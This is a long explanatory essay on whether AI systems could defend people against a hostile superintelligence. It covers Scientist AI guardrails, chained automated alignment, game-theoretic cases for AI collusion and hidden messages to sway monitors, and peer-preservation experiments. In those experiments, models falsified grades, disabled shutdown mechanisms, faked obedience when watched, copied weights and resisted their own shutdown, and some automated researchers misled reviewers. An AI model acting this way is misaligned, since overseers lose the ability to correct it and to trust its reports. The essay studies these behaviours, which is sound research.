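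For example, an agent that protects a hospital's network might propose disconnecting a server, under a rule that it must not endanger patients. If "endanger" means causing an injury, Scientist AI estimates the risk at 0.2%. If it also covers delaying an urgent blood test, the estimate is 3%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action because the risk is too high under at least one reasonable reading of the rule.

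A fixed risk threshold works badly in an emergency. Suppose an attacker is already inside a hospital's network, and patients face a 40% chance of harm if the agent does nothing but only 10% if it disconnects the server. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the agent from disconnecting it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a test that compares the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. The test divides the odds of harm if the agent acts (0.11 here) by the odds if it doesn't (0.67) and takes the natural logarithm, which gives about −1.8. A negative result means that acting is safer, so the guardrail lets the agent disconnect the server.

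Small risks can also add up. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a 1% threshold would approve them all, and people should expect about ten to cause harm. People would also need to limit the total risk.

### The safety case for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues also argue mathematically in the 2026 paper that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Scientist AI by accident. They consider harms that would require the system to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and the guardrail must wrongly approve all of them. If it wrongly approves dangerous steps one time in ten, at random, the chance that it approves all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. To approve such plans reliably, a system would have to be pursuing a goal, and the training method doesn't reward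 it for doing so.

The paper's main result is that the chance of getting a dangerous system is at most C × R. Possible systems are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If at most one system in a billion were dangerous within any group, and training could make dangerous systems at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million.

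Those two figures are invented, because nobody has measured C or R. The authors give reasons to expect both to be small. They also set out requirements for sorting facts from claims, but they don't yet have a finished procedure that meets them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

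For a defender, the argument's omissions matter more than the uncertainty about C and R. The argument doesn't cover adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to mislead the system, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the choice of training data. A hostile superintelligence could design such queries and tamper with that choice. It would look for the kinds of step that the guardrail misjudges and build a plan from those, rather than propose dangerous steps at random, so the figure of 0.1²⁰ would no longer apply. It could therefore defeat even an honest guardrail with no goals.

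A guardrail also checks only the systems that people connect to it. It could stop a careful company's own agent from doing harm, which would make premise 1 less likely to be true. But a hostile system running on rented servers in another country wouldn't be connected to a guardrail. To stop that system, people would need something that can act. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting from a Scientist AI that developers have turned into an agent, with its guardrails still in place. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, so the circularity objection applies again in the situation where people would most need a defender.

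### What LawZero has built

By November 2026, LawZero had a theory and funding but hadn't yet shown a working product. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and it plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

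In September, the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars), The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The money will pay for more researchers and for computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

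For now, LawZero wants only to make a guardrail that fits onto existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio's 2025 plan was to adapt ordinary language models first and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. The early guardrails may therefore be useful but lack the freedom from goals that makes the proposal interesting, because ordinary language models have already learned to imitate people, including people with goals. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment in which existing models often detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but that experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

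### Trust passed down the generations

People might be able to make a superintelligence trustworthy with help from weaker AI systems. They could start with a system weak enough for them to check thoroughly and use it to help make a slightly stronger one trustworthy. That system would help with the next, and so on up to the superintelligence. Developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and this plan would give AI systems a large part in training and approving their successors.

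*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes a version of the plan and then criticises it. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer releases the new agents, which then help assess the generation after that. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

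Small steps can still add up to a large risk. If loyalty has a 98% chance of surviving each of 20 steps, the chance that it survives all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If checks catch and repair 80% of the failures, the chance of a lasting failure at each step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that loyalty survives all 20 steps rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

| Share of failures that checks catch and repair | Chance of a lasting failure at each step | Chance that loyalty survives 20 steps |
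|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| 50% | 1% | 82% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 97.5% | 0.05% | 99% |

The checks clearly help a great deal. But 92% still leaves about one chance in 13 of ending up with a disloyal superintelligence, and the checks would have to catch nearly every failure to bring that down to one in 100. A failure early in the chain is especially bad, because a disloyal generation would then help to check its own successor. (This is before asking whether a defender might side with the system it was supposed to stop.)

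The calculation also assumes that checks work as well on the twentieth generation as on the first. The checks may get worse as the systems become harder to understand. If they catch 80% of failures for ten generations and none after that, the chance of success drops to about 78%.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about developers who overestimate their checks. Suppose a developer uses three checks, each of which catches 80% of failures. If the checks are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of failures get past all three, and loyalty has a 99.7% chance of lasting 20 steps. If all three miss the same failures, they are no better than one, and the chance is still 92%. A developer who wrongly assumed the checks were independent would put the risk of losing loyalty at about 0.3% when it was about 8%.

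They expect blind spots like this because copies of one model share their training, and so may make the same mistakes. Training a model on human approval also tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see from the name that it is taking a test.

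Even loyal, honest agents working with honest people could produce a convincing assessment that was wrong. And current models aren't always honest about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. The testers could easily spot these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

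A developer who wrongly trusts a superintelligence may not get a chance to correct the mistake, whereas in most sciences a mistake eventually shows up when someone builds on it. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, but this did no great harm before experiments corrected them.

Bengio and his co-authors would use Scientist AI as the research assistant for designing a safe superintelligence, since a helper with no goals would have no motive to sabotage the work. If Scientist AI works, it would be a better start to the chain than an ordinary agent. But it could still make honest errors, which are what worry Bowkis and colleagues.

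### An experiment with automated researchers

The best evidence that AI systems could help make other AI systems trustworthy comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model with it, and then saw the score and tried again. The agents couldn't train the small model to copy a more capable one.

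Chen and colleagues withheld one of the tests from the agents to check whether the improvements were real. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untreated model on this test for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours to come up with a method. The people covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human method on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The people couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a developer could afford many attempts.

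One part of the study comes closer to the succession plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some training in good behaviour but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released version, after its full training, scored 72%.

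This is a small step towards the plan. The two models were close in ability, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve. People also chose the ten problems and supplied the means of measuring them. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

Some of the automated researchers cheated. Out of 1,601 methods, the monitoring system flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. However, the 2.4% counts only the cheating they caught. The reviewer that confirmed each case was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that most of the agents ran on, so it probably shares any blind spots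 they have. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

They also point out that automated researchers can't make progress on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. A tester can easily measure flattery by stating a false opinion and seeing whether the model agrees, but it is much harder to measure whether a defender would stay loyal after beating every system that could restrain it. A tester could stage that situation, but a superintelligence might recognise that it was staged, and nobody could safely run the test for real.

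## Whether AI systems would join forces against humans

People may not need a single AI defender they can trust if they use several AI systems and reward each one for exposing the others. Similarly, a shopkeeper who suspects both her cashiers can have each count the other's till, and she loses money only if they collude.

This plan doesn't require any of the systems to be loyal. Systems that are misaligned with people are probably misaligned with each other too, since a system whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to help one whose goal is to make stamps. If a system gains more by exposing a plot than by joining it, self-interest alone could be enough for premise 4 to hold.

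### The price of a betrayal

Suppose a paperclip system and a stamp system are considering a joint takeover with a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, they split 100 units of resources equally, and if it fails, they get nothing. Each therefore expects 0.3 × 50 = 15 units on average. A system that is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average result) would expose the plan in return for any guaranteed reward above 15 units.

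Say people offer 16 units. The stamp system might try to keep its partner quiet by promising it more than half of the winnings. A promise of 54 units would be enough, because 0.3 × 54 = 16.2. But if people make the same offer to both systems, each needs about 54 units to stay quiet, and there are only 100 to share.

Breaking up a larger plot takes a smaller reward. If ten plotters had the same chance of winning the same 100 units, they would expect an average of 3 units each. An offer of 4 units to whoever revealed the plot would tempt at least one of them, however they divided the winnings.

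The reward needed to persuade a plotter to inform rises with the plot's chance of success. If two plotters were 90% likely to succeed, each would expect 45 units, so an informer would want almost half of what people were trying to protect.

Whether an AI system would join others against humans also depends on its attitude to risk. If it values resources in proportion to their square root, a 30% chance of 50 units is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 4.5, so people could dissuade it by offering slightly more than that. But a system that could do nothing useful with fewer than 40 units would turn down a guaranteed 30 for the same gamble.

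Without a reward, rivalry isn't enough to make one system betray the other. The paperclip and stamp systems both lose if people switch them off, so their contest isn't zero-sum like chess, where one side gains whatever the other loses. Each would rather they took over together and tossed a coin for the winnings than be switched off. Yudkowsky argued online that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but that developers have nowhere near enough control over a system's goals to build such a pair.

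### The case for an alliance

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people could not keep several superintelligences divided if the systems had similar abilities and none of them cared about people.

1. The AI systems want resources that people hold, and could get more of them by working together.
2. They can negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than they can with people.
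3. Each round of negotiation lets them adjust the terms to suit themselves, and people miss most of the rounds.
4. The final deal therefore benefits the AI systems and leaves people out.

Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation to the resources it wants and its rival into a trap, in return for protection. The nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet the rival's diplomats many times before they see her again, and they hint at her offer to win small points in other disputes. The rival comes to suspect a trap, which makes her offer less valuable, and then makes the first nation a better offer. The two nations divide the land between them, even though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

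In the story, the two nations also have other business, such as a trade treaty, that a betrayal over the tribe could spoil. The numerical example leaves this out. If keeping quiet would earn the paperclip system another 10 units in later deals with the stamp system, people would have to offer it more than 25 to talk. Ruthenis compares people's reward to a couple of extra paperclips offered to a system that is negotiating over a galaxy.

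A commenter on the post objects that real colonial powers mostly fought each other, while local peoples took sides and sometimes benefited. The commenter thinks the Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asks how often colonised people came out ahead. The Cherokee example offers little reassurance, since the United States drove most of them from their land in the 1830s.

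A more important flaw in the comparison is that people start with advantages over AI systems that the tribe didn't have over the colonisers. People build the systems, can choose what they know about each other, and can switch them off. Ruthenis's argument is therefore strongest for systems that have already escaped human control. Other systems would need to reach a deal while people were watching them.

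### How AI systems might make a deal

AI systems plotting a takeover also have to trust each other. Suppose two of them agree to share the winnings. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that system gets 4 points and the other gets none. Whatever its partner does, a system gains a point by breaking the agreement, so both break it and get 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

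#### Reading each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how computer programs could avoid the problem. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and the programs can read each other's text. One suitable program compares the two texts and cooperates if they are identical, but otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, they get 3 points each. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can do better by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

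Tennenholtz also proved that, in games with any number of players, programs like these can sustain any outcome the players could bring about. The only condition is that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Ten plotters could submit programs that keep a secret as long as all ten texts match, and that punish the owner of any text that differs. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the result shows only that a deal is possible.

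The matching trick is also fragile, because one extra space in a program would make it fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Such a program treats two opponents alike if they act alike. Two programs that each began by running the other would never finish, but they can avoid this if each has a 1% chance of cooperating without running the other. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average, and every program in it cooperates.

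In Tennenholtz's setting, a computer runs exactly the programs that the players submitted. Two AI systems on different companies' servers would have no such guarantee, so one could show the other a harmless program and then run a different one.

#### Merging goals

AI systems could also agree to build a successor that wants what all of them want, and hand everything over to it. Good imagined something like this in 1962, when he expected the American and Russian machines to merge into one.

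Merging can be better for both systems than dividing the winnings. In Grace's example, one system wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube. A successor that made red cubes would give each almost everything it wanted.

Other goals are harder to combine. Ruthenis suggests giving the successor a weighted sum of the systems' values. Suppose it gets one point for each paperclip and one for each stamp. If a stamp takes slightly fewer resources to make than a paperclip, the successor will make only stamps, and the paperclip system will get nothing from the deal. The two systems would have to choose the weights very carefully, or tell the successor to spend half its resources on each.

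The AIs would also have to build the successor together, and Ruthenis accepts that each might try to sabotage the work in its own favour. People sometimes overcome similar problems with treaties, and Ruthenis expects superintelligences to do at least as well, perhaps with cryptographic methods that would let the successor start only if it had the agreed values. But they could hardly build it while people were in control, so for some time they would have only the expectation of building it later.

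#### Reasoning alike

Ruthenis also describes how AI systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. There are fewer ways to reason well than to make mistakes, so superintelligences might come to reason very much alike. Each could then predict the others by looking at its own thinking. It could expect them to join a conspiracy and share the winnings fairly if it decided to do so itself, and to cheat if it planned to cheat.

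Ruthenis compares AI systems to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when questioned separately. A third suspect, whom they don't know, tells a different story and looks like a liar. People would be in the third suspect's position because they couldn't predict what the AI systems would decide.

Suppose a system thinks its partner is similar enough to make the same choice with probability q. With the scores above, keeping the agreement is worth 3q points on average, and breaking it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. Keeping it is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Copies of one model might easily meet this condition, but a paperclip system and a stamp system from different companies might not.

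Even then, the system has to treat its own choice as a guide to its partner's. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, since one choice doesn't cause the other. Good reasoning doesn't remove rivalry either. Two perfect chess players would think very much alike and still try to beat each other. And two criminals who could equally well name any of ten cafés in their alibi have only a one in ten chance of choosing the same one. AI systems would likewise have to settle on the same plan, when to act and how to divide the gains.

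### Whether AI systems can see inside each other

Reading code and merging goals both require an AI system to find out another system's actual goals. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and even its developers can't reliably read its goals from them. Another AI system might not be able to either, especially if a rival company keeps the numbers secret.

An AI system that stole a copy of another model could run it without understanding it, make it thousands of offers, and see how it responded. But the copy might suspect a test and change its behavior, as it might with human testers.

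Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences would solve this problem, and that each could work out an exact description of its own goals. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on AI takeover points out that people could use the same methods. If a stamp-making AI could prove its goals to a paperclip-making AI, a defending AI could prove its loyalty to people. The reader adds that if AI systems plotted by email, a person could pose as one of them and ask about the plan.

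Ruthenis answers that superintelligences would keep the method to themselves or give people a fake one that they couldn't check. This is plausible if superintelligences find the method first. If people find it earlier, with help from weaker AI systems, they could use it to choose the AI systems that defend them. So it matters a great deal who finds the method first, and nobody knows who will.

### Separate systems with separate tasks

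K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding by deciding how they work together. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of many AI services rather than one all-purpose agent. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates his argument about collusion and sets out conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

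| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| A plot can survive some refusals | One refusal can ruin a plot | Have several critics check every answer |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims | Train some to propose plans and others to find faults |
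| Any system can talk to any other | They have few ways to communicate | Connect only those that need to exchange information |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see the results | They make each decision once and see little | Use fixed models that forget each job when it ends |
| They all know the situation | They don't share that knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

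Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Several AI systems propose designs and criticise each other's. The city's engineers choose a design, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then do the work in stages, while separate systems check the budget and the safety rules and report to people.

If one of the designers tried to hide a back door in the software that controls the gates, it would need the critics to keep quiet. But the critics would have different training and would gain by finding faults. They might not know which system had written the design, and they would have no way to communicate with it privately. Drexler thinks people could get trustworthy answers from such a group without trusting any of its members.

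Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so he isn't troubled by examples of arrangements that wouldn't. Other people's replies in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* question how useful that claim is.

Yudkowsky argues that if twenty entities are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating with each other, people shouldn't expect to design a situation that prevents it, because the entities may think of something people didn't. Drexler answers that anyone who dismisses a promising approach needs "something like a theorem", rather than a general remark about clever beings. Yudkowsky agrees that some possible group of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor, but he doubts that present training methods could produce such a group in time, or that the betrayal would necessarily help people.

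Yudkowsky is more willing to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but he asks what they could do to protect people from a much stronger system six months later. Drexler would have them help design and build physical defences before the stronger system exists. That may be a good plan, but it depends on building them in time, and it would be little help to anyone who has to stop a hostile system now.

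Yudkowsky also worries about the training that monitors would need, because a system that detects other systems' lies has to understand minds and deception very well. He would prefer a system that thinks about one engineering problem and never about minds, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about them.

Adam Jermyn thinks that a claim about what is possible doesn't much help a developer choose between approaches. He considers collusion between copies of the same model reasonably likely, and says that nobody knows how to prevent it. Vladimir Nesov adds that people have often tried to get good results from competing flawed systems, and that this often fails. A system might behave so well that neither people nor other AI systems could tell how it would act in a different situation, so a critic might miss a plot even if it would gain a lot by reporting it.

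Drexler shows that collusion isn't inevitable, which is enough to answer people who reject every plan that uses more than one AI system. But companies would have to choose his arrangement, and many are moving away from it. They sell general models trained on much of the same text, and they build agents that retain information from earlier work and communicate with each other. Even if a hospital buys its diagnosis system and its safety monitor from different suppliers, both may run on the same model.

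### Copies and shared flaws

The number of AI systems in a plot affects its secrecy much less if the systems are copies. Suppose ten systems are plotting, and each independently has a 5% chance of informing people. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 systems, it is under 1%. But if the systems are all copies that decide alike, either all of them inform people or none do, so the plot stays secret 95% of the time however many there are.

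| Plotters | All decide independently | Copies of three models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 86% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 86% | 95% |

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They start out the same but may receive different instructions and see different evidence, so one may talk while another stays quiet. The table still shows why a company that runs 1,000 copies of one model to watch one another may get very little protection.

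The table also assumes that a plot needs every plotter to stay silent and that people act on an informer's warning. If people believe an informer only one time in five, each independent plotter has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, and a group of 100 has a 37% chance of keeping it secret.

Adding more systems can even help plotters if they need only a few members. Say a plot needs three systems, and each available system has a 10% chance of being willing to join. The chance that at least three are willing is 7% among ten systems and above 99% among 100. This is why Drexler wants arrangements in which a plot fails unless every system joins it. Even if enough systems were willing, they would still have to find each other without approaching one that would report them.

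Copies can also fail together without agreeing to anything. Ruthenis suggests that AI systems could hide messages in ordinary text, such as in slightly odd phrasing, and that the first such message a monitor finds might be a good argument for changing sides. If the argument had a 10% chance of persuading each monitor, it would persuade all five of a group of unrelated monitors once in 100,000 attempts. If the five were copies that reacted alike, it would persuade them all one time in ten. A message that confused the model would be just as dangerous, even if the model had no goals of its own.

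Drexler accepts that copies will give the same misleading answer to the same question, and says that for some purposes people should treat any number of them as one source. But he also thinks copies could be useful, because people could save a model's state, run it again with small changes, and see whether its story stays the same. This usually can't be done with a human suspect, who would remember the earlier interviews. But repeating the interview won't reveal much if the model always behaves well when it might be in a test.

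### Owners and rivals

AI systems may not all end up on one side with all people on the other. The reader who suggested posing as an AI system also expects companies to run most AI systems, to want them obedient, and to use other AI systems to monitor them. Each company could look inside its own models, but not easily inside a competitor's. On this view, a bank's AI system is more likely to work with the bank against another bank than to join the other bank's AI system against humans.

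Karnofsky replied that nobody should take this degree of control for granted. If companies could reliably keep very capable systems obedient, premise 4 would already be well supported.

The commenter who raised colonial history expects AI systems to divide differently. Some would be at least partly aligned with people and could ally around that shared interest. The others would then have to form an alliance of convenience, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The commenter expects the partly aligned systems to have an advantage because they have more in common. But alliances of convenience can also be effective. In the same war, the Soviet Union first worked with Germany and then did much of the fighting against it, without sharing its new allies' values.

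Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo compared AI systems to lawyers in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a language that their clients barely follow and may deal with each other for years, yet they don't usually conspire against the people they represent. The comparison shows that Ruthenis's advantage in communication doesn't always lead to an alliance. But judges and other lawyers understand the work well enough to notice misconduct, and they can end a lawyer's career. If only other superintelligences could understand what a superintelligence had done, it would face less risk of being caught and punished.

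Divisions between owners would make a single conspiracy among AI systems less likely, but they would not make everyone safe. An AI that defended its owner might ignore attacks on other people, or help carry them out. People who owned no powerful AI system would depend on the goodwill of those who did.

### Whether an AI system would believe the offer

A reward of 16 units breaks up the original plot only if the informer expects to receive it. If the paperclip system thinks there is a 50% chance that people will pay, people must offer more than 30 units to beat the 15 it expects from the takeover. If it thinks the chance is 10%, they must offer more than 150, which is more than the takeover could yield in total.

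An AI system promised a reward for exposing a takeover plot would have reasons to doubt that people would keep the promise. Once it had exposed the plot, people would no longer need its help. They would also know that it had considered a takeover, which would be a good reason to retrain or delete it. Without legal rights, it couldn't sue for the reward. People could give it the reward immediately, perhaps as computing time, but they would be handing resources to a system they had just found to be misaligned.

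The other plotters' promises may be no more reliable, since the stamp system might keep everything after a takeover. If the paperclip system thinks its partner has only a 60% chance of sharing, the plot is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 50 = 9 units. People can lower the figure further by posing as plotters. If there is a 40% chance that the supposed partner is really a person running a test, the plot is worth only 5.4 units, before counting any punishment for failing the test.

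So the outcome depends partly on which promises an AI system finds more believable. If AI systems could prove their intentions to each other but people couldn't bind themselves, Ruthenis would probably be right. If nobody could make a binding promise, an AI system might prefer a small payment now to a share of the world later.

Rewards would also encourage AI systems to report plots that don't exist. Suppose people use 1,000 pairs of systems, and ten are plotting. If all ten plots lead to a report, and 5% of the innocent pairs produce a false one, people will receive ten true reports and about 50 false ones. Someone would have to work out which were true, or ask another AI system if the evidence was too complicated to judge.

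## What experiments show about models' treatment of other models and of people

An AI system with no part in the plot and nothing to gain might still be lenient toward the accused system when judging such a report. Researchers have looked for this leniency in current models by letting one model influence whether another survives.

### Grading a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from American and Chinese companies for peer-preservation, or protecting other models from shutdown. (Press reports from April list only seven models, without Claude Opus 4.5.)

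Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain, which gave it a routine task, such as grading a second agent's financial results, marking 20 of its answers, or clearing a server the company was about to retire. The company's documents and files showed that doing the task properly would eliminate the second agent. In one version, the company would shut down any agent that scored below 80%, and the second agent's answers deserved a lower score. Nobody asked the model to protect the second agent.

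The model also had a record of its past dealings with the second agent, its peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up study by the same group, describes the standard set-up, in which the two had played 47 rounds of games about trust and sharing that were unrelated to the task. A good peer had cooperated generously and had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A neutral peer scored 5.2, and a bad peer, which had nearly always acted selfishly, scored 2.1.

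The researchers counted four kinds of misconduct:

- giving false results, such as a pass for a peer that had failed
- disabling the mechanism that would shut the peer down
- obeying the shutdown rule more often when people were supposedly watching
- copying the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server

A model may pass a failing peer just because it marks generously, so the researchers also measured how often it inflated marks when the company's documents didn't mention shutdown, and subtracted that rate. If a model inflated the mark in 60% of runs with the threat of shutdown and 20% without it, its misconduct rate would be 40 percentage points. They measured faked obedience similarly, by comparing runs with and without supposed human monitoring.

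All eight models protected their peers in some way, and they did more for good peers than for bad ones. The rates varied a lot. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. When the other agent was not a partner, the figure was about 15%, according to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report. Gemini 3 Pro engaged in all four kinds of misconduct and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, relied mostly on deception, according to tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian report.

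Suppose a company used Gemini 3 Flash to monitor 200 failing agents, and the model behaved as it did in the experiments. It would let the company shut down about 170 of them if it had no friendly history with them, but at most one if it did. The company could therefore reduce the problem cheaply by choosing monitors that have never worked with the agents they judge, or that can't remember doing so. Drexler recommends forgetful models for a similar reason. Choosing such monitors wouldn't remove the problem, though, because models sometimes protected even peers that had treated them badly.

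Unlike most of the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown, which it called "unethical" and "harmful". It argued that the peer deserved an appeals process, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn she didn't know why this model behaved differently.

Open refusal damages human control much less than deception, because a company knows it needs another monitor when its monitor refuses to grade a peer, but not when the monitor inflates the grade. Haiku's refusals are close to those of a pharmacist who won't fill a prescription but doesn't hide the drug. Even so, a defending AI that refused to shut down a hostile system during an attack would be of little use, even if it were honest about its reasons.

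### Self-protection in company

Having a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% on average with one. In their written reasoning, some models treated their own survival as important for the peer's sake. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, reasoned that if the company shut it down, its peer would "lose its partner".

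A separate experiment by Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found larger increases. Four models made decisions about their own shutdown, with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Some models overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully.

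Gemini 3 Pro resisted shutdown once in 100 trials when tested on its own, a rate a developer might have thought acceptable, but almost one time in three when working beside a peer. Defending AI would nearly always work alongside other AI systems, so testing it alone before use could miss most of the problem.

### When the colleague is a person

The original experiment couldn't show whether models protect AI systems in particular or anyone they have got on well with. In April, Song said her team had not yet studied whether models would also try to save human employees from being fired. Another group tested this later in the year, after repeating parts of the original experiment with five of the eight models.

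The repeat confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter's group also got different results from those it had published when it reran its unchanged experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, in which case the 99.7% figure describes a version that no longer exists, but nobody outside the company can check.

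The second group then replaced the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would dismiss if the model gave a low score. Everything else stayed the same, including the history of trust. Across the four models they tested, the researchers found no significant difference between how much the models protected the person and how much they protected the AI peer.

This is evidence against loyalty to AI as such, because models siding with their own kind should have protected the person much less. Similarly, a teacher who raises her nephew's marks to prevent his expulsion doesn't seem to be favouring her family if she does the same for every pupil.

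The result fits better with one of the explanations in Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026). Developers train models not to cause harm, and the models may extend this lesson to the "harm" of deleting a working AI partner. Models may also have absorbed human habits of loyalty from their training text, in which colleagues often cover for each other. Anthropic might have encouraged the idea in its own models by telling Claude that the company will try to preserve the weights of its retired models, although it doesn't tell Claude to protect other AI systems.

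The behaviour is disobedience whatever its cause, because OpenBrain had decided what score an agent needed and asked for an accurate report. A manager who inflates a struggling employee's review may be acting out of kindness, but she has taken the decision away from her employer and hidden that she did so. If models are lenient towards everyone, they may also be lenient towards a hostile system.

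Misunderstanding explains little of this misbehavior, at least in Kimi K2.5. The second group found that in 99% of the runs where the model misbehaved, its written reasoning included a statement that the action conflicted with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

The comparison between people and AI peers makes a strong preference for AI unlikely, but it could have missed a mild one. The paper's text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, while a table in the appendix gives 100. With 50 runs on each side and rates near one half, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, and with 100 the figure is about 14. In addition, an older AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the scores and refusals from the transcripts, and the researchers checked only a sample of 50 by hand.

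The researchers also looked at how the behaviour changed with model size and training. In one Chinese model family, Qwen3.5, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven. The researchers suggest that small models may be worse at noticing when they are being tested, in which case the larger ones might only look better. If the decline is real, it would be good news for anyone who wants to use a very capable model as a defender.

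In a small open model, later training changed the form of the misconduct more than the amount. The rates for all four kinds totaled 16.3 points after the first stage of post-training, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 at the end. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while faked obedience rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had removed most of the misconduct.

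### A choice between an AI and a person

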